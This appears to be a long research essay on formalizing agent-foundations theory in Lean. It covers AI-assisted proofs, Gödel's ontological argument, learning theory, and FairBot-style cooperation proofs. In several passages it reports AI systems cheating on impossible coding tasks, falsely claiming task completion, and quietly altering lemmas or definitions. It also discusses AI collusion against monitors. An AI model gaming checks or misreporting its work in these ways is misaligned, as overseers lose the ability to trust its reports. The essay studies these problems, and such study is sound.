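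The table is a good answer to the charge of false security, because a reader who sees a theorem's six hypotheses is less likely to overestimate it than one who sees only the conclusion. But it would still omit assumptions built into the definitions. For example, a theorem about one human forecaster deciding whether to trust one AI forecaster has no hypothesis that there is only one AI, because its definitions don't allow for a second. Readers would have to think of asking whether the theorem still holds in a world with thousands of AI systems, without a listed hypothesis to prompt them.

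Dougherty now wants to use formal methods on ordinary software around AI systems, such as the programs that control remote logins, and to let an AI act only through code that the AI can prove meets a specification. He treats this as one layer of defence among several, and does not think anyone can write a specification for human values that would withstand a powerful system's attempts to exploit it. Omohundro, whose proposal for provably safe machines relies much more heavily on specifications, told Dougherty that he would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world.

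### What difficult mathematics used to show

Readers could once reasonably infer from an elaborate mathematical model that the economist who published it had thought about the problem for a long time. The model might still be wrong, but few people would do that much work on an idea they had not examined. AI has weakened this inference because it can now produce the mathematics for anyone who asks.

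To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 of every 100 proposed theories are carefully thought out. Suppose also that before AI, 80% of the careful theories and 10% of the careless ones came with impressive mathematics. Then 16 careful theories and 8 careless ones would have looked impressive, so an impressive-looking theory had a two-in-three chance of being careful. If AI lets 95% of both groups include impressive mathematics, that chance falls back to one in five, and readers can no longer use the mathematics to judge how much care went into a theory.

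The author can be misled as well. Working through a proof by hand tends to show a researcher where an idea is weak, because the proof requires conditions that the idea doesn't provide. An AI system asked for a theorem can add those conditions as assumptions and report success. In a recent project on trust between logical inductors, questioning the AI about its Lean proofs several times revealed big differences between what it had claimed and what Lean had verified.

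The old signal was unreliable, so its loss shouldn't be regretted too much. Economists have published plenty of elaborate models that turned out to be useless, and readers who could not follow the mathematics sometimes gave it more credit than it deserved. Lean also restores some of the lost information more reliably, since an accepted proof is much better evidence of valid reasoning than an impressive appearance was, although it can't show whether anyone thought about the definitions.

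Readers can look for that evidence in how the research was produced. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, distinguishes between evaluating research and evaluating the process that produced it. People do both with human colleagues, often without noticing, because they usually have good reason to think a colleague is honestly trying to get things right. For AI-assisted theory, a researcher could publish the conversations behind a result, so that others can see which definitions the researcher tried and why some failed. This would provide some evidence, though an AI system could also make up a convincing history of rejected ideas.

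### Judging ideas that nobody can test

The weakened signal would matter less if people were good at judging theories of agency directly. Carlsmith thinks they are not, and he explains why by sorting research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a language model's error in predicting text. Ordinary science can rely on experiments, and often on formal methods such as mathematical proof. In what he calls conceptual research, neither helps much, and people can only think and argue about a claim. Relativity introduced new concepts but isn't conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Carlsmith includes work on the nature of agency and on formalizing the concepts used in alignment, and groups it with philosophy and futurism, where disagreements persist and people have a poor record of telling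 good work from bad. Theorems about agents are a mixed case, since Lean can at least check their proofs.

Recent results suggest that being able to measure progress also matters when AI agents do the research. In August 2026 Anthropic described agents that developed training methods against ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their methods did better than ideas from experienced human researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The agents made this progress because they could use benchmarks to see which methods worked, but no benchmark measures whether a definition of agency has improved.

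*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, develops the problem in more detail, assuming that the AI systems doing the research are not deliberately sabotaging it. The paper calls a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, and its first example is proving a mathematical result. A task is fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria, like deciding what a paper's results imply. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe way for experience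 to correct such mistakes.

They also expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones. Training rewards a model for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those the judges miss. If this is right, adding a proof checker will eliminate invalid proofs, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be in the definitions, hypotheses and English explanations. In developers' tests that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. Similarly, an AI system asked to prove a false lemma can't get an invalid proof past the kernel, but it can change the lemma without saying so.

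Having many results does not necessarily help. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Together they look convincing, but if they all rely on the same mistaken picture of how models work, they can all be wrong. Ten theorems that use one definition of trust carry the same risk. Lean makes it easy to find every theorem that depends on a given definition, but it can't detect that two different definitions leave out the same thing.

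One reason for optimism is that ordinary science also needs conceptual thinking. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gives an example from neuroscience. Published figures for how quickly cells reabsorb certain signalling chemicals included one of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. Repeating the experiments would not resolve the conflict, because both results are real. The likely explanation is that the shorter time is how long the chemical takes to clear the gap between cells, and that the experimenters assumed this was the same as reabsorption. Companies that want AI to do biology will therefore want AI that notices such assumptions, and agent foundations could benefit from the same ability. Carlsmith agrees that there will be market pressure in this direction.

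For the harder cases, he also proposes that AI systems first automate the experimental part of alignment research, where people can judge the results, and then help test methods for evaluating conceptual work. They might check, for instance, whether a model trained to judge easy problems also judges harder ones well. Another commenter points out that a model could succeed on the easy problems because it has learned what good research is, or only because it has learned what looks good to people. These two models would give different judgments on exactly the problems that people cannot judge.

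The commenter with the neuroscience example raises a more basic difficulty with any definition an AI system proposes. If the system points out an omission, such as that a definition of trust ignores self-fulfilling forecasts, a person can usually confirm it, but a person has no way to confirm the system's answer that nothing is missing. The commenter reports that language models already fail to point out conceptual confusions in the ideas he shows them.

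Carlsmith replies that other fields face much the same problem. Researchers who ask an AI for a more efficient model architecture can't verify that it found the best one, but they can still use what it finds. The comparison is fair for much of science but less reassuring for agent foundations. An architecture is worth having if it improves on the last one, but a definition of trust that overlooks one way of exploiting people could be worse than none if people rely on it to decide how much power to give an AI system.

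## The view that formalizing helps to find the right concepts

On a third view, definitions are the slow part of agent foundations, but people find good ones partly by trying to prove theorems with bad ones. A failed proof, a missing hypothesis or a counterexample can show what is wrong with a concept, so trying to formalize it is worthwhile even if nobody ever relies on the finished theorem.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described the general pattern in his 1976 book *Proofs and Refutations*. His main example is Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8, 12 and 6, which gives 2. A square picture frame with mitred corners has 16, 32 and 16, which gives 0. Cauchy's proof starts by removing one face and stretching the remaining surface flat, which can't be done with the frame. It is more useful to turn this failed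 step into a definition, and claim the formula only for polyhedra that can be stretched flat once a face is removed, than simply to declare that the frame is not a real polyhedron. There was little reason to define that class of shapes before someone tried the proof.

*My research agenda in agent foundations* describes a similar loop, in which Altair defines a concept, analyses key examples and proves theorems. Sometimes a generalization drifts away from the example it started from, and Altair has to go back and analyse the example again.

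Even a theorem whose assumptions don't hold can help researchers find the right concepts. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that a person can rank any two gambles, and most uses of it also assume that the ranking stays fixed. Human preferences often fail both conditions, so a better theory would have to allow for incomplete or changing preferences. *Failure might imply existential catastrophe*, a post on the case for theorems in alignment, concedes that rigorous arguments matter less if people can align AI systems by trial and error. When testing a real system would be too dangerous, formalizing lets researchers do a kind of trial and error on paper.

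### Gödel's argument for God

The best-documented test of this view on a philosophical argument is the logician Kurt Gödel's 1970 sketch of a proof that God exists. Like a theory of agents, it relies on a concept that nobody had pinned down, in this case a "positive" property. Gödel gave axioms for it instead of a definition. Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, sets them out in several variants, and in words they are roughly:

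1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, the other one is positive too.
3. The conjunction of any number of positive properties is positive.
4. A positive property is necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

A being is *God-like* if it has every positive property. In the 1970 text, an *essence* of a being is a property that necessarily implies every property the being has. A being *exists necessarily* if each of its essences necessarily has an instance.

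Being God-like means having all the positive properties, so by axiom 3 it is positive. It is also possible, because an impossible property implies every property, so if one were positive, every property would be positive by axiom 2, which contradicts axiom 1. Some possible world therefore contains a God-like being, and by axiom 5 this being exists necessarily. Being God-like is one of its essences, so every world that is possible from there also contains a God-like being. If possibility is symmetric, so that our world is possible from that one, our world contains one too.

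### What the machines found

The 1970 axioms contradict each other. A property that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself, implies every property, so by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. Nothing can then exist necessarily, because that would require something to have the impossible property. But necessary existence is positive by axiom 5, so an impossible property is positive, and the contradiction with axiom 1 follows as before.

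*Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) lists this inconsistency among the new findings from computer-supported work on the argument. A recent Lean version, *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026), derives the contradiction under three readings of "there exists". The fix is to require that an essence of a being be a property the being has. The logician Dana Scott's variant already included this requirement, and Benzmüller reports that one of Gödel's own earlier versions did too. The computer had therefore probably found a slip rather than a deep confusion about essences, though readers of the 1970 text had missed it.

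*Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019) shows that Scott's variant is consistent using Nitpick, a program that searches for small models of a set of axioms. Nitpick found a model with one world and one God-like being. The same study proves *modal collapse*, the result that whatever is true is necessarily true.

Suppose it is raining, and let g be a God-like being. Then g has the property of being such that it is raining. Being God-like is an essence of g, so it necessarily implies every property g has, including this one. Every possible world contains a God-like being, so it is raining in every possible world. The same reasoning works for any truth, so nothing could have been otherwise.

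The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had raised modal collapse as an objection long before, so here the machine only confirmed it. Most people would take the collapse as a sign that something in the axioms is too strong. But Benzmüller also cites Srećko Kovač, who argues from Gödel's own texts that Gödel intended it. Both sides can accept the checked theorem and still disagree about whether the collapse is a defect.

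### A proof that was too easy

In 2025 Benzmüller and Scott left three questions open, mostly about whether Gödel's argument still works if possibility is not symmetric. Automated provers had found no proofs, and Nitpick no counterexamples. The first proofs came within a day of a talk Benzmüller gave on the questions in July 2026, but he did not circulate them because they seemed to depend on properties such as "being at world w". Isabelle, the proof assistant he used, can express such properties because it represents a proposition as a set of worlds, but the logic of Gödel's argument cannot refer to a particular world. It was therefore unclear whether the proofs, though correct in Isabelle, were also proofs in Gödel's logic.

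*Proofs Without Nominals*, which first appeared in September 2026, answers all three questions without such properties, in both Isabelle and Lean. The first answer came from an unexpected reading of axiom 3. Suppose that our world contains no God-like being. Choose a collection of properties that varies from world to world:

- At a world without a God-like being, the collection is empty. Everything satisfies all of its members, because there are none.
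- At a world with one, it contains "God-like" and "not God-like". Nothing satisfies both.

Something satisfies the whole collection exactly when its world has no God-like being, so the conjunction of the collection is the property "no God-like being exists". At our world the collection is empty, so all its members are positive, and axiom 3 makes the conjunction positive. The conjunction implies "not God-like", which is then positive by axiom 2. But "God-like" is also positive, which contradicts axiom 1. So there is a God-like being at our world after all, and the proof does not require symmetry.

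Benzmüller found this too quick to be convincing, since Gödel probably did not have the conjunction of no properties in mind. He therefore restricted axiom 3 to collections with at least two different members. The answers stayed the same for Scott's variant and one repaired version of Gödel's. In another repaired version, the axioms no longer implied that a God-like being is possible. That version avoids the 1970 contradiction by changing what "necessarily implies" means, so that an impossible property implies nothing. Because axiom 2 also uses the changed notion, the axioms allow a countermodel with one world, in which the only positive property is the impossible one. When Benzmüller confined the change to the definition of essence, the axioms again implied that a God-like being is possible.

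This is close to Lakatos's pattern. A suspicious proof led to a narrower axiom, and a countermodel then showed that an earlier repair was in the wrong place. In the versions Benzmüller recommends, the restricted and unrestricted forms of axiom 3 are also equivalent given the other axioms, which would be hard to see by reading the axioms. A critic who objects to the empty conjunction therefore gains nothing from the restriction and would have to give up some other axiom.

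The countermodels came from Nitpick, and Benzmüller notes that Lean has no comparable tool. Researchers who write agent theory in Lean would have to find the small, strange models themselves or ask an AI system to look for them. Lean can check a model once it is written out, as it did for the one above.

### Whether "positive" means anything

None of this work settled what a positive property is. Axiom 1 requires an answer for every property, including being taller than two metres and having an even number of hairs. It is hard to say whether each of these properties is positive or its negation is, or what would make an answer correct.

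Scott's axioms have a model with one world and one inhabitant, in which the positive properties are the properties that the inhabitant has. The inhabitant could be a pebble. It would have every positive property, and would therefore be God-like, and the axioms would still hold. The axioms specify how positive properties relate to each other, but they don't connect the word "positive" to goodness or to anything else people might worship.

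Formalizing ruled out one set of axioms and showed what others imply. This is useful to a person who thinks she has a clear idea of positivity, because if she rejects modal collapse, she has to revise the idea or the axioms. She first needs an opinion about modal collapse, though. Similarly, a researcher who learns that a definition of trust implies that trusting parties always agree has to decide whether she accepts that implication before she can judge the definition.

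### Hidden assumptions in learning theory

Statistical learning theory, the study of how well a model fitted to a sample will do on new data, is a more practical example. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) formalized a large part of it in about 30,000 lines of Lean. They spent about 500 hours supervising Anthropic's Claude Code, which wrote most of the detailed proofs.

One of their main results is Dudley's entropy bound. It concerns a family of random quantities indexed by points in some space, and it bounds the expected value of the largest one. The bound depends on N(ε), the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the space. With D for the size of the space and σ for how strongly the quantities vary, it is

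E[max Xₜ] ≤ 12√2 · σ · ∫₀ᴰ √(log N(ε)) dε.

Zhang and colleagues found that textbooks typically leave out hypotheses, such as the existence of certain averages, or hide the constant in front. Their version states both the hypotheses and the constant, and also requires, among other things, that the random quantities vary continuously across the space. More generally, they report that ordinary proofs often leave out technical conditions and blur the difference between claims that always hold and claims that hold with probability one.

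*Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in large-sample theory. A textbook phrase that looks clear can correspond to several different formal statements, and the standard books state slightly different conditions.

These omissions are real but only mild evidence for the view. Statisticians already had the right concept of a random process, and finding the missing conditions did not lead them to replace it. Formalizing made the theorems more precise. In agent foundations, proponents hope it will also show when a definition is wrong.

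The same project shows that a failed proof doesn't reveal whether the statement is false or the proof attempt was inadequate. Zhang and colleagues found three false statements in their library that had survived several rounds of review by the AI. One of them used a rectangle to bound the area under a curve from above, which works if the curve keeps falling but can fail if it rises again. The AI kept leaving a `sorry` and proposing bigger rewrites of the code. The statements were recognized as false only after people constructed counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating a persistent `sorry` as a reason to recheck the statement.

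Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, try to automate this diagnosis. Their AI system classifies each failure as a mistake in one derivation, a bad overall proof plan, or a problem with the theorem itself, and changes the theorem only in the last case. They tried it on nine subproblems from open problems in learning theory. Two runs ended with theorems that matched the original question, and the other seven ended with special cases, restricted methods or extra conditions. These seven results can be informative, but each answers a different question, so the system records how every new theorem relates to the original. AI reviewers rather than a proof assistant judged the proofs, so even the two full matches need further checking.

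### The risk of formalizing too early

Formalizing a new concept could also entrench a poor definition. Once hundreds of theorems depend on a definition, changing it may break all of them, and researchers may keep it because they have already built so much on it. The usual reply is that AI makes rewriting easy, so people can discard definitions.

The best evidence for the worry comes from Wei and colleagues. They warn that an AI agent may hide a claim it can't prove in a definition as well as in a theorem's hypotheses. Statistical definitions depend on each other in many layers, so a bad one affects everything built on it. Their answer is an auditing agent that compares each hypothesis and definition with a textbook, but a new theory of agents has no textbook.

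*From Agents to Axioms* reports a run in May 2026 in which AI agents proposed 67 changes to a Lean library for learning theory. Within about 62 hours, 60 of the changes had passed the checks and been merged. The run shows how fast AI can add to a library, but not how much work it takes to replace a definition that other parts of the library depend on.

Benzmüller's project comes closer to supporting this view. With help from Claude, he compared five readings of the conjunction axiom and proved the main results again under the one he preferred. He also had to revise a concept of his own. He had written a program to detect proofs that refer to particular worlds by examining the terms each proof substitutes, and he conjectured that this check was enough. Björn Lindheim, using a system of Claude agents, found a proof that passed the check and still depended on such a reference. Benzmüller corrected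 the program and adopted a stricter condition. Lindheim's system answered several of his remaining questions within days.

This is one small project led by an expert, so it is weak evidence about a library that many people use. There seems to be no documented case of a bad definition surviving in a proof assistant because changing it took too much work, and no direct measurement of how much AI reduces that work. Easier rewriting could even defeat the purpose of formalizing if an AI system repairs every failed proof by adjusting the definitions and people never see the failures they were supposed to learn from.

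## Which results of agent foundations have been written in proof assistants

All three views depend on having theorems, so it matters to each how much of agent foundations consists of theorems that can be written in a proof assistant. Some of the most thorough formal work is about programs that read each other's source code, and the central result in that area is short enough to work through in full.

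### Programs that prove things about each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Defecting earns one more point than cooperating whatever the other player does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

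The prediction can change if each player submits a program that reads the other program's code before choosing. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit CliqueBot, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. However, two CliqueBots that differ by one comment will defect against each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

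*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if one exists, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. PA can express facts about programs and proofs by coding them as numbers.

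A FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent does. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955, even though this seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs, and mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

### Löb's theorem

The notation □φ stands for the arithmetical sentence "φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA)". Löb's theorem is that PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") only when it also proves φ. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ, even though these implications only assert that what PA proves is true.

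Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is 0 = 1. In that case, □φ → φ means that PA does not prove 0 = 1, and so that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
2. PA proves that if φ → ψ and φ are both provable, then ψ is provable.
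3. PA proves that if φ is provable, then □φ is provable too.

The proof also uses a self-referential sentence Ψ, "if Ψ is provable, then φ", which a standard construction in logic produces. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines the argument in words for the case where φ is "the agents will cooperate". Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA can prove "if Ψ is provable, then φ" as follows. If Ψ is provable, then □Ψ is also provable by fact 3. Since φ follows from Ψ and □Ψ together, φ is provable by fact 2, and so φ holds by the assumption. The statement just proved is Ψ itself, so PA proves Ψ. By fact 1 PA also proves □Ψ, and from the two it proves φ.

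### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". By the definition of FairBot, A holds exactly when B is provable, and B holds exactly when A is provable. Let P be "A and B".

1. Suppose that P is provable. Then A is provable, and so is B.
2. Since B is provable, A holds. Since A is provable, B holds. So P holds.
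3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA proves "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

Both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The argument does not depend on the two programs being identical. Barasz and colleagues point out that it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and for some that search for proofs in different formal systems.

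FairBots cooperate with each other because they need a proof to cooperate but don't need one to defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell also studied CupodBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same argument with the two actions exchanged shows that two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds friendlier than FairBot. Few people would guess this from the descriptions of the programs, which is a good reason to want proofs in this area.

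### What the formal version must define

Here is a short Lean version of the FairBot theorem that looks right:

```lean
theorem fairbots_cooperate (Provable : Prop → Prop)
    (split : ∀ P Q, Provable (P ∧ Q) → Provable P ∧ Provable Q)
    (loeb : ∀ P, (Provable P → P) → P)
    (A B : Prop) (hA : A ↔ Provable B) (hB : B ↔ Provable A) : A ∧ B :=
  loeb _ fun h => ⟨hA.mpr (split _ _ h).2, hB.mpr (split _ _ h).1⟩
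```

The hypotheses `hA` and `hB` define the two FairBots, `split` is step 1 of the derivation, and `loeb` is supposed to be Löb's theorem. The last line is the proof, which follows the derivation above.

The hypothesis `loeb` misstates Löb's theorem. The theorem is that if PA *proves* □P → P, then PA *proves* P, but the Lean hypothesis is that if □P → P is *true*, then P is *true*. No consistent system satisfies this. If P is 0 = 1, a consistent system has no proof of P, so □P → P is true, and the hypothesis would make 0 = 1 true. The Lean hypotheses can all hold only if every statement counts as "provable".

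Under that interpretation, FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot, a program that always defects, because "DefectBot cooperates" counts as provable. The theorem's hypotheses can be satisfied, so it isn't vacuous, but the programs it describes cooperate with every opponent.

A correct statement of Löb's theorem removes the mistake but still allows this degenerate case, in which every sentence is provable. The usual laws of provability all give conditions under which some sentence is provable, so they hold in this case too. These laws alone are enough to prove that FairBots cooperate with each other, but not that FairBot behaves any differently from a program that always cooperates.

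A second theorem rules out the degenerate case by showing that FairBot defects against DefectBot if PA is consistent. PA proves that DefectBot defects, because this follows from its code. If PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent. So FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and it defects. Consistency must be assumed because PA cannot prove it. PA therefore cannot prove that "DefectBot cooperates" has no proof in PA, but PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, can. Barasz and colleagues call this distinction essential.

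Even consistency is too weak an assumption to prove that no opponent can exploit FairBot. Suppose a version of FairBot searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system is consistent, by Gödel's theorem. Suppose also that the opponent cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and otherwise defects. The system proves that this opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates, but the opponent actually defects. The theorem must therefore assume that the system is sound, which means that everything it proves is true.

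Correcting `loeb` would not be enough to fix the Lean code, because Lean treats any two true propositions as equal, so `Provable` can't distinguish true propositions that have proofs from those that don't. A formal version has to define the sentences of arithmetic, their proofs, and the programs as separate objects in Lean, which takes far more work than the derivation.

### Open-source games in Lean

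In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) did this work in about 159,000 lines of Lean. They fixed one formal system, PA with two extra symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". They also measured the length of each proof in symbols, because a real program can only search for proofs up to some limit k. FairBot with such a limit is called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem to limited proof searches in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), and the extended theorem helps prove that two DupocBots cooperate once k is large enough.

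People designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's models wrote most of the Lean code over about two months. The code contains no `sorry` and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. The project builds on Foundation, an existing Lean library for mathematical logic, and someone who trusts that library has ten further definitions to check. This is good evidence for Miranda's view that people can concentrate on the statements, at least in an area where they already knew what they wanted to define.

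One of the project's results was new. It settles what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, which Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and each search into the other. It also turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had found a proof that it cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

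This argument depends on a choice in the definitions. Duclaux and colleagues gave the two actions symmetric roles in their formal system, and included an axiom together with its mirror image so that swapping the actions would never change a proof's length. In a system that coded cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, the mirror image of a proof might not be a proof of the same length, and the argument would need repair. They say that they have settled the question for their own system, a qualification that the summary "Lean has confirmed the outcome" omits.

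Some other pairings remain open, because it can be hard to prove that a search has failed. For example, a program might search for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, which is impossible in a sound system. So the search fails and the program defects. It is therefore true that the program defects against itself, but no proof of k symbols or fewer shows this.

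The game-playing program CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates. For that it needs a short proof that CupodTrollBot's search, which is also limited to k symbols, fails. Nobody knows whether one exists. If it does, the proof system can prove in only about n symbols that it has no contradiction of length n or less, and whether such short consistency proofs exist is an unsolved problem in logic.

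Because the problem is unsolved, Duclaux and colleagues proved two conditional theorems about DupocBot and CupodTrollBot. If the short proof exists, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot cooperates. Lean proofs settle 34 of the 36 possible pairings in their main collection of eight programs, and the other two depend on the unsolved problem.

The open cases can affect further calculations that use the outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with higher scores become more common. Every population they sampled from the eight programs ended in full cooperation when they assumed that the short proofs do not exist, and 95.9% did when they assumed the opposite. None of their theorems relies on either assumption.

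One reason to study cooperation between AI systems is that it can be harmful. If one system is supposed to report another's misbehaviour, cooperation between them is collusion. The research therefore also covered programs with only partial information about their opponents. In one series of simulations, every population ended in mutual defection when the programs' information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which opponent they faced, and in full cooperation when it removed 48%. Lean checked how the individual programs play, while the population results come from ordinary simulations of those outcomes.

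### Smaller projects on the same programs

Barasz and colleagues had already checked their results by computer in 2014, without a proof assistant. They studied *modal agents*, programs whose actions depend only on whether certain statements about the opponent are provable. Two of the researchers wrote a program that calculates how any two modal agents play each other. A. M. Berns has since formalized modal agents in the Lean library *Formalized agent foundations*. According to Duclaux and colleagues, this part of the library treats provability without a limit on proof length.

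*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a Lean library of nine programs that search for proofs up to a limit. People wrote the proofs for all 45 pairings by hand. The paper also reports that an AI pipeline, starting from ordinary-language descriptions of the strategies, proved 40 of the 45 results again without help. The 89% success rate is impressive, but people had already supplied a working set of definitions and shown that all 45 theorems could be proved.

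An informal description may fit more than one program. FairBot cooperates with itself and no opponent can exploit it. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is there only one FairBot?*, who had worked on the question with Claude, describes another program with both properties, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. The two programs get different results against PrudentBot, a program from the 2014 paper that cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against the commenter's program, because proving that this program defects against DefectBot would require PA+1 to prove its own consistency. An AI system asked to formalize "a fair program that nobody can exploit" could choose either program, and Lean would accept its theorems.

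### Commitments, teachers and agreement

Other projects formalize results about agents that do not read each other's code. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* studies the Stag Hunt, a game in which players do best if both cooperate, but cooperating alone is risky. Ondras proves in Lean that declaring "cooperate" is never worse than declaring "defect", and is sometimes better, if all agents act through a wrapper that holds them to a declared choice. The result covers games with two players and a class of games with any number of players.

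The wrapper relies on a source of information, called an oracle, which the theorem explicitly requires to be truthful. Ondras gives one example of an oracle that meets this requirement and one that does not. The first shows that the theorem isn't vacuous, and the second shows that the requirement rules some oracles out. Including such a pair would be good practice for any theorem about trust. The secure hardware and digital credentials that might make an actual oracle trustworthy appear only as a design sketch, outside the formal proof.

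*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) presents a partly formalized theory of when an agent that has learned a rule from a teacher can safely do without the teacher. Suppose the agent knows that the rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and answers 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd, but it does not know which digits. The true rule adds the last two. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary), and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that uses only the third digit from the right gives the same answers, but the two rules disagree about the number 1.

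The third question was wasted, because the answers for 3 and 5 already determine the answer for 6. If the agent had asked about 1 instead, it would have known the rule completely. Lu's general theorem is that the replies guarantee correct answers on all future inputs exactly when the questions together cover every independent direction in which the possible inputs can differ. This example has three directions, one for each digit.

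Lean has checked that criterion, a lower bound on the number of questions, and a working learner for an agent with a finite list of candidate rules. It has not yet checked the complete version of a learner that can revise how it chooses questions, or several of the links to computability theory. The project compiles without `sorry` or extra axioms, so someone who ran only the usual checks could conclude that the whole paper was verified. To prevent this, Lu lists every unproved obligation and provides a separate test that fails until all of them are proved.

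Several formalized results from economics and game theory are also useful for agent foundations. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains a Lean proof of Aumann's agreement theorem. Under this theorem, two people who start from the same prior probabilities must assign an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. An AI prover produced formal proofs, and people cleaned up the final version by hand. *GameTheory (Lean 4)* covers finite games, including the theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium in randomized strategies. It also covers influence diagrams, graphs that show what each agent knows and what its choices affect. There are also Lean versions of expected-utility theory.

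Results closer to the centre of the field have also been written in Lean in 2026. Some are about trust between logical inductors. Another is in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), which concerns a question from the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy.

Interest in formalizing these topics predates current AI systems. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used the proof assistant HOL to work on reflection, which is reasoning within a formal system about that system's own proofs. Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Fallenstein formalized Löb's theorem in Agda. Cartesian frames, which describe mathematically how an agent's choices and its environment jointly determine what happens, have been formalized in HOL. A Lean proof accompanies doubly-efficient debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having two of them argue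 in front of a judge with limited time.

### What is hard to formalize

Some theories in agent foundations are already precise enough for a proof assistant, but they need a lot of background to be formalized first. A logical inductor has good beliefs in the sense that it is computationally hard to win bets against it. To state this in Lean, an author needs to define the betting market and the computationally feasible betting strategies, and to represent mathematical sentences as data. The lemma about natural latents that compares three approximations to a probability distribution would take much less work to formalize, since it needs only finite probability distributions and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. AI assistance should help most with the theories that take the most work, as it did with the 159,000 lines on open-source games.

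More AI labour would not help in the same way where researchers have no definition to formalize. Even for modal agents, where every outcome is computable, nobody has found a satisfactory definition of the best program. The obvious definition, a program that does at least as well as any other against every opponent, fails because of TrollBot, which cooperates with a program if and only if that program cooperates with DefectBot. A program must therefore give up points to DefectBot to gain TrollBot's cooperation, so no program can do best against both. The forum post *modal combat* concludes that there is probably no deeply useful notion of optimality for these programs, and its author has moved on to decision theory for logical inductors. Lean can check that TrollBot rules out this one definition, but it cannot show that every reasonable definition fails, because nobody has said formally what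 would make a definition reasonable.

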